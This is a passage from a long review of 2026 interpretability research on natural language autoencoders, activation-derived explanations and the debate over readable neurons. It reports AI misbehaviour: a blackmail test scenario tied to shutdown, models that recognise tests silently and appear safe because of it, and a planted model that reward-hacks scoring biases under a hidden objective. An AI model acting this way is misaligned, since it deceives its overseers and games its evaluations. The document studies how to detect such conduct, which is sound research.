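Adding a large enough multiple of $\Delta$ to the residual stream at the line break stopped the model from rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. This is decent evidence that the model plans its rhyme at the line break, though adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely.

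Another experiment partly answers that objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the explanations to describe the code as penalising even numbers, replacing only the words about reward with words about penalties, and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. But the setting was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

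### Unspoken awareness of tests

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently because it recognises them. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent the suspicion without writing it. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

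To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

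Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

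These results support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts as aware, because $1-0.999^{50}\approx 0.049$. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's written statements did, probably because the sampled tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence.

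### The auditing game

The researchers also gave NLAs to an auditing agent in a version of the hidden-objective game that Anthropic developed in 2025. The agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited biases in the models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Haiku had learned of 52 such biases from a fictional Oxford study. The agent won if it discovered that Haiku knew it was exploiting known biases.

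Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA's output sometimes mentioned the invented Oxford study by name. However, the NLA didn't help agents find more of the individual biases, and it gave no advantage when agents could search the pretraining text that contained the study.

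Two details make this result harder to interpret. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which an NLA provides. They also made the verbalizer from a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights. It may have recalled the study when given a related activation, even if the activation didn't contain it. The clue would still be useful to an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model represented at that token.

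### Confabulation

NLA explanations contain many false statements, known as confabulations. One explanation of the rabbit poem quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the text had no such line. Readers can easily catch mistakes about the text, but explanations may be equally unreliable about what a model suspects or plans, and there is no text to check those claims against.

Explanations are more reliable about the general theme than about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's work showing that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about other details. Many of the false claims are nearly right. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a related source that the passage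 didn't mention. Claims that recur in the explanations of several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for repeated themes.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in Anthropic's models, even though removing a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Two groups that trained NLAs on smaller open models found that the rate rose. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. By the end, 78% to 84% of the claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text. The explanations were still very informative, since a judge given only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

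Zhang and Turner tested how much depends on the warm start. They trained one NLA on Claude's usual guesses about what a model was representing, and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

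The two ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although over 99% of the second one's claims were false. The researchers used a small model and a fifth of the usual data, and their ordinary NLA was much less truthful than Anthropic's. Claude tended to quote the last word of the text correctly even when told to write only falsehoods, and that word may have carried much of the information. An NLA warm-started only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which concerns the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

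Reinforcement learning did remove some unhelpful text. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and training does not discourage such claims.

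### What a good reconstruction proves

If the reconstructor sees only the explanation and recovers 70% of the variance in new activations, the explanation must contain a lot of information about them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the test establishes nothing more, because an explanation can identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

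A small change to an NLA shows why. Let $\tau$ be a rule that swaps "dog" and "cat" wherever they appear in a text. Suppose the verbalizer applies the rule to everything it writes, and the reconstructor applies it again before reading. Two swaps cancel out, so

$$\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(\tau(\tau(z)))\|_2^2=\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

Every explanation about dogs is now about cats, but the reconstruction error is exactly the same, so the loss does not favour the true version. Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it make the words likely to keep their ordinary meanings.

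Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. These results are good evidence against codes based on exact wording or word order, but they can't rule out codes based on meaning, like the dog-and-cat example, because translation preserves what an explanation is about.

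Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small NLAs trained on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false words. A separate reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer relied much less on those words but still used the true ones, so the false words were a code that the verbalizer and its own reconstructor had developed while training together.

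Dingeto tested an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one specific claim at a time in its explanations, such as a name, and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Still, the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the gist of an explanation, so a high score is no reason to believe a particular name or number.

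Lek and colleagues point out that the loss can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a correct explanation narrows this to "horizontal". The reconstructor's best single guess is then the average of left and right, which is zero, the same guess it would make without the explanation. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. Knowing that the direction is horizontal helps with this. For Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, while the explanations remained about as useful.

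Even a true description of an activation may not explain the model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict what a model would do if its prompt were different. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 read many such transcripts and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions.

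The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that was edited. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's explanations identified that part as a cause in only 0.6% of cases. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise reports that a better reconstruction of activations doesn't necessarily give a better reconstruction of behaviour. NLAs had helped in the auditing game, where the model had a single, deliberately planted motive, but they may not help explain ordinary behaviour, which has many small causes.

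### Explaining features from their directions

Researchers also applied this kind of training to the older task of labelling a dictionary's features. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) explains a sparse autoencoder's feature without using any text that activates it. The researchers insert the feature's direction partway through a language model's layers and fine-tune the later layers to write an explanation. The training examples are Neuronpedia explanations that a judge model had filtered for quality.

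After training on 48,000 examples, the version built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 agreed with Neuronpedia on 52% of new features that had passed the filter, compared with 36% after 1,500 examples and under 2% without training. It agreed on 64% of features from another, unseen dictionary for the same layer. Agreement was lower for smaller models and later layers, and the 1-billion-parameter version never exceeded 20% on comparable features.

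The main benefit is speed, because once trained, the model can label a new dictionary without anyone running the subject model over millions of tokens to collect examples. It can also describe combined directions. When the researchers inserted the features for love and coffee together, it wrote "love of coffee".

Meng and colleagues trained SAEVerbalizer on explanations derived from activating text, although they also hope to avoid superficial explanations based on such text. Agreement with Neuronpedia shows that the model has learned to produce similar labels, which may share the same mistakes. In a few selected cases, its label was better. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens or score the explanations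 by whether they predict activations.

### Examples that the subject model can check

In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues published *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They train a model to write texts that activate a given direction, rather than a description of it. They call this model a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). A metamodel is a model trained to interpret another model's internals. The MAEM's output resembles the top-activating examples that researchers had used since 2013, but the texts are new.

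The MAEM first learns from pairs of directions and texts, then trains by reinforcement learning. To score a text $x$ for a direction $\mathbf{v}$, the program runs the unmodified subject model on it and finds the token whose activation $\mathbf{h}_t(x)$ points most nearly the same way:

$$s(\mathbf{v},x)=\max_t \cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}_t(x))$$

If the cosines for a three-token text are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.8, the highest of the three. The reward comes from the subject model, so there is no second trained model with which the MAEM could develop a private code. Anyone with the subject model can check an example by running the model on it.

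One passage in the tests described letters that stopped after a telegram and a drawer with a ration book, but never mentioned war. From the activation at the last full stop, the MAEM wrote a sentence about a man who hadn't come back from the war. The researchers compared a MAEM for Qwen3.6 27B with an NLA and with a search through 10 million tokens of web text:

| Test | MAEM | NLA | Text search |
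|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the text's activation to the target (1 is perfect) | 0.80–0.87 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.60 |
| Judge identifies the concept behind a steering direction | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Text names the unstated concept in a passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Text names the unstated link in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The first row favours the MAEM because the MAEM is trained to increase this similarity. The NLA was better at naming things the model represented but hadn't written, though its explanations were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to contain the right word.

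Running an example through the subject model confirms that the text activates the direction, but a reader may still misidentify what the examples have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown in 2021 how readily people see patterns in a direction's top texts. The examples may also cover only part of what activates the direction. On 512 features from a dictionary that the MAEM hadn't trained on, at least one of its eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time. But when a language model wrote explanations from the MAEM's texts, a judge using them recognised only 38% of other activating texts, compared with 71% for explanations written from real text. The MAEM tends to write similar examples because its reward counts only the best token and gives no credit for variety.

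For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 texts worked. Most of these features were rare, and many depended on position or layout. The MAEM failed on 29% of features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a single direction sometimes doesn't contain enough information about the context in which a feature activates. If so, NLAs and activation oracles should have trouble with the same features, but nobody has tested this yet.

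## The return to neurons, late 2026

Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders all require researchers to train a second network, largely because the neurons of the original network seemed too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI interpretability startup, rejected this view in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It attracted a lot of attention, partly because Cammarata had helped to establish the view by co-writing the 2020 paper on InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. He had also started the 2023 project in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons.

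Others had already gone back to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can be as good a starting point for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. For subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of features and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. But a small circuit is useful only if people can tell what its neurons represent, and Cammarata's essay is about whether they can.

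### Another look at the classic cases

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now believes that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. This explanation is plausible for cat faces and the fronts of cars, but it less clearly accounts for cat legs, which also activated the neuron.

The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, so the dog neurons weren't storing "car". He knows of no other published circuit that shows this pattern, so the direct evidence for superposition in real image networks was always limited.

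The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with some later improvements in network design, keeping the model size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts together, the retrained layer should have been just as mixed, because it had no more neurons than the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a strong argument about InceptionV1, but it may not extend to language models, which have far more concepts to represent than an image classifier does.

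Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which, during training, a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so this explanation needs evidence from the neuron's history. Cammarata says he has followed neurons through training and found this pattern wherever he has looked.

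### The dispute over superposition

Whether neurons are readable and whether superposition exists are partly separate questions. Bricken and colleagues had shown in 2023 that training can favour a neuron with two meanings even without superposition, so disproving superposition wouldn't show that every neuron has a single meaning. Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition either, because it could exist outside the neurons.

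In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes this second position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward (MLP) layers. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. A transformer with 40 layers, each with four neurons per dimension of the residual stream, has 160 neurons for every dimension. Linsefors also doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile for a network, and notes that when Goodfire split a model's feed-forward weights into separate parts, fewer parts were active than there were neurons.

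If she is right, both sides are partly correct. Researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need a learned dictionary for the residual stream, where Anthropic and others trained many of their sparse autoencoders. The toy models that made the idea of superposition influential also stored their signals in a narrow bottleneck, which resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

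### Why 90% and 1.7% measure different things

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He contrasts the 90% figure, the essay's most quoted, with the 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

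A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In Qwen3 and many other recent models, a neuron has two sets of weights, which give a "gate" value $g$ and an "up" value $u$. Its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if $u$ is −2 instead, it is −5.7. If $g$ is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3 when $u$ is 2. The strong positive and strong negative activations can respond to different things, so Cammarata counts them separately. This makes the standard easier to meet. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

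More importantly, the two figures measure success differently. The 2023 project scored explanations, so a neuron could score poorly because GPT-4 missed its pattern or predicted its activations badly. Cammarata's estimate is a judgement about whether a pole's activations belong together. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and steam engines of the period. Cammarata would count this as one function with offshoots. But a simulator given only the explanation "the *Titanic*" would fail to predict the activations on steam engines, which would lower the score. The neuron could therefore count towards Cammarata's 90% but not the 2023 project's 1.7%.

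The models and tools were different too, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, which depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on choices such as whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. He included it because early readers of the essay wanted at least a rough number.

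### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Each of its feed-forward layers contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. The researchers, who included Cammarata, tested three ways neurons might be unreadable: they might play no identifiable role on their own, respond to too wide a range of inputs, or be too hard to explain precisely enough to predict.

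They first asked how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 expert neurons active in each layer. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For comparison, an average token activated just under 300 features in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The result is a reason to focus on strong activations, which earlier critics had called misleading. Oikarinen and Weng had found that a neuron's most activating images account for only a minority of its effect. Their finding is compatible with this result because they ranked the inputs to a single neuron, while this result comes from ranking the neurons active on a single token. However, an average loss can hide serious damage to a few rare abilities.

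Tigges and colleagues then described neurons by their role in circuits. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same causal role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

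Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote explanations, which the researchers tested in several ways. In the detection test, a judge used the explanation to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. This is the easiest of the tests. Random text rarely resembles the text that activates the neuron, so a judge given the explanation "American states" for the Colorado neuron would do almost as well as one given "Colorado".

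Simulation is much harder. Tigges and colleagues had a model predict the neuron's activation token by token, and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions could repair. The predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of this is repairable, a score of 73% means that the simulation repairs about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. This is still impressive compared with OpenAI's explanations from 2023, most of which scored close to zero on a similar test with random text. But Tigges and colleagues report their result only for strong activations, and simulating a neuron doesn't require information about its effect on the output.

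In the last test, a model used the explanation to write new text, and some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a wrong explanation, but an incomplete one could be enough. For example, a paragraph packed with Colorado place names might exceed the corpus maximum without mentioning tornadoes.

### What a neuron adds to the output

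In two posts published through Anthropic on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap examine what neurons output. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can try to interpret that vector instead of the texts that activate the neuron.

To do this, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in July. The lens measures how small changes to the activations at one layer affect the later calculation, and averages this over many token positions. It uses the average to translate a vector into the words that the vector makes the model ready to produce. Unlike VocabProj, the lens accounts for the layers between that layer and the output. The average can be noisy, and *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026)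 describes a newer version that mostly discards the kinds of activation that give poor readings.

The clearest example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is in the output, where the neuron adds "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). Transluce's 2024 description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

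By this standard, neurons look much cleaner. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The share of neurons with a clear meaning could still be lower than 99%, since a neuron whose output the lens can't put into words presumably wouldn't count as adding two concepts either. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, so a label from one layer is somewhat useful in another.

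They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be interpretable even when it is spread over many neurons. The need to change many neurons fits what Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2, where changing one neuron never changed an answer as predicted.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether the neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their top-activating texts, their explanations and the lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

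The steering result is better than sparse autoencoders had achieved on *AxBench*, although the tests were different. One likely reason is that Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what each one adds to the output, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found to be important. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Neurons suit this task because each one in the new model has a counterpart in the original, so an auditor can compare the two models without training a new dictionary.

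### Learned features that resemble neurons

In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that some features in learned dictionaries were almost copies of single neurons. They studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. These "neuron features" read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as the neurons they matched, and were active on the same tokens, though only about a third as often. Across 13 public transcoders, they made up roughly half of all feature activations in late layers but were much less common in early layers.

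Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the only part of a transcoder that consistently corresponds to something in the layer itself. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, neuron features tended to reappear, while the others varied more. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. The pattern is less clear in larger dictionaries. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, and only 10,500 of those were neuron features. Large dictionaries therefore seem to contain thousands of other reproducible features, although these are active fairly rarely.

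Direct comparisons gave mixed results:

| Test | Better method |
|---|---|
| Keeping the model's predictions close to the original | Neurons, after training a small correction |
| Reconstructing the layer's output | Transcoders |
| Recognising concepts in 113 classification tasks | Neurons, or about equal |
| Detecting specific two-word phrases | Transcoders |
| Telling activating texts apart, strongest activations | About equal |
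| Telling activating texts apart, whole activation range | Transcoders |

The first two rows suggest that part of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does. But the neurons needed some training as well. Without the correction, keeping only the strongest neurons worked worse than a transcoder on both measures.

Neurons matched two-word phrases far less often than transcoder features did. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in its top example, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. The neuron figure was higher, at 20.1%, in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons.

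### Objections

The last row of the table supports one of the oldest complaints about neurons, that their strongest activations follow a clear pattern but their weaker ones don't. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a very small Gemma model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A third responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its explanation scored 0.93, so a high score didn't mean the neuron had a single subject. Defenders of neurons could reply that weak activations hardly affect the output, or that these neurons might look coherent when judged by their effects on the output, as the "John" neuron does. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the defenders' claim harder to refute, because any apparent counterexample may be too weak to matter or may fit a common function that hasn't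 been found.

Goodfire's sparsity result also came from a single model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so tracing a prediction in a larger model means examining far more neurons.

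Goodfire had also excluded the "shared expert", the part of each layer that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. With all the neurons ranked together, it needed 12%. The model is therefore less sparse than the headline figure implies, though most activations were still dispensable.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the same issue as the 2021 study of BERT, that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The post asks for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations like these, and an explanation that works on ordinary web text may fail there. The post also proposes a sensible minimum standard, which is that an explanation should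 predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

Some well-known researchers were unimpressed by the original essay. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Media Monitor*, reported that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a big change for the field. Goodfire's November paper partly answers Potts by supplying measurements, but it doesn't answer Hilton, because every neuron in a model could be labelled correctly without anyone understanding how millions of them work together.

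Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such combinations. It cites earlier work in which small sets of neurons carried out arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting the range a number falls in, so explaining how a model computes a sum would require describing the whole set.

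### What would decide between neurons and learned features

A fair comparison would score neurons and features on the same texts, across the same range of activations, and against near misses instead of random text. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would at least show whether other people agree on what counts as one job.

A more demanding test would replace the activations of every neuron in a layer at once with activations simulated from the explanations, do the same with a dictionary of features, and compare how well the model still predicts text. Tigges and colleagues measured the damage from ablating individual neurons, but errors that hardly matter for one neuron could add up over a whole layer. Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on features in 2024, but they used simple word patterns instead of English explanations. Another useful test would remove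 the neuron features from a transcoder and measure what the remaining features contribute. If those features improve the model's predictions beyond what its neurons already provide, the dictionary has found something that the model uses and its neurons don't show. If they improve only the reconstruction, there is little reason to train a transcoder for that layer.

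## The organisations that did the work, and how their aims changed

Automated interpretability spread from a few university groups to large AI companies, nonprofits and startups. Nick Cammarata, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, moved to Goodfire, and many of his colleagues also changed employers. Mechanistic interpretability, the wider field that studies how networks work internally, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Over the same period, many researchers lowered their ambitions. Several groups had hoped to understand whole networks, but by the end of 2026 the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were putting more immediate safety problems first.

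### University groups and the OpenAI team

Researchers at MIT built Network Dissection, MILAN and MAIA, mostly to find out what networks learn. They could use public image networks, so other groups could repeat and criticise the work. Some university researchers later joined new organisations. Sarah Schwettmann, who co-led MAIA, helped to found Transluce. Atticus Geiger co-wrote the Stanford audit of OpenAI's explanations and later co-wrote Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).

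In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that Chris Olah worked on interpretability first at Google and then at OpenAI. Olah and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic and made interpretability central to the company. The team that explained GPT-2's neurons in 2023 was therefore OpenAI's second interpretability group, and it didn't stay together for long either.

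Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the alignment team they had led. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists Jeff Wu's employer as Anthropic and William Saunders's as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Dan Mossing, who had found neurons for similes, stayed at OpenAI. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (1 December 2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing described work with the company's interpretability team on why models misbehave. Their earlier method compared a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave, and picked out the features whose activations changed most. The 2023 project had tried to explain every neuron in a model, whereas the 2025 work looked for the few features behind a particular failure.

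### EleutherAI, Neuronpedia and Transluce

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to train open language models comparable to OpenAI's. It later trained the Pythia models, which other researchers used to test many of the first sparse autoencoders. Its main contribution to automated interpretability was software, released in 2024, that made explaining and scoring features cheap enough for people outside the large companies to label all the features in a sparse autoencoder.

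Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Language models soon wrote most of the explanations, and the site became a shared catalogue for dictionaries from several organisations. It also hosts newer tools, such as a demonstration of Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved Jacobian lens on an open Qwen model. They developed the lens in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and released its code. Anyone can try the lens on their own text, which isn't possible with a lens for Claude.

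Transluce launched in October 2024 as a nonprofit that builds open tools for understanding AI systems. Its first releases included descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. It later published Predictive Concept Decoders, a method that Barez describes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. An encoder, trained on about 100 million tokens of web text, reduces a model's activations to 16 active concepts. A decoder then predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts alone, so a reader can trace each answer to a short list of concepts, which isn't possible with an activation oracle.

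### Goodfire

Goodfire is a commercial company founded in 2024. Its founders say in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that they started it because "every frontier model is a black box". They want to edit models as well as understand them.

In April 2025, Goodfire raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic, according to Pillsbury (2025), a law firm that advised the company. It also announced Ember, a platform that gives customers access to a model's internals. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Torrence, reporting for Bloomberg, puts its total funding at $209 million. By September 2026, Goodfire was offering Silico, a product with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

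That autumn, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The reported acquisition price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* added that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

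The price is weak evidence of whether Cammarata is right about neurons. Goodfire also had tools for the kind of problem OpenAI was facing. In September, Goodfire had published probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

### DeepMind turns to measurable problems

On the same day as OpenAI's post, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. Researchers now start with a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, then choose a "proxy task", a related problem they can test on current models. If the goal is to find hidden objectives in future systems, the proxy task could be to find one that colleagues have planted in a current model. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading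 the model's written reasoning.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests, but largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic ran the model on two contrasting prompts, took the difference between the activations, and subtracted a multiple of it during the tests:

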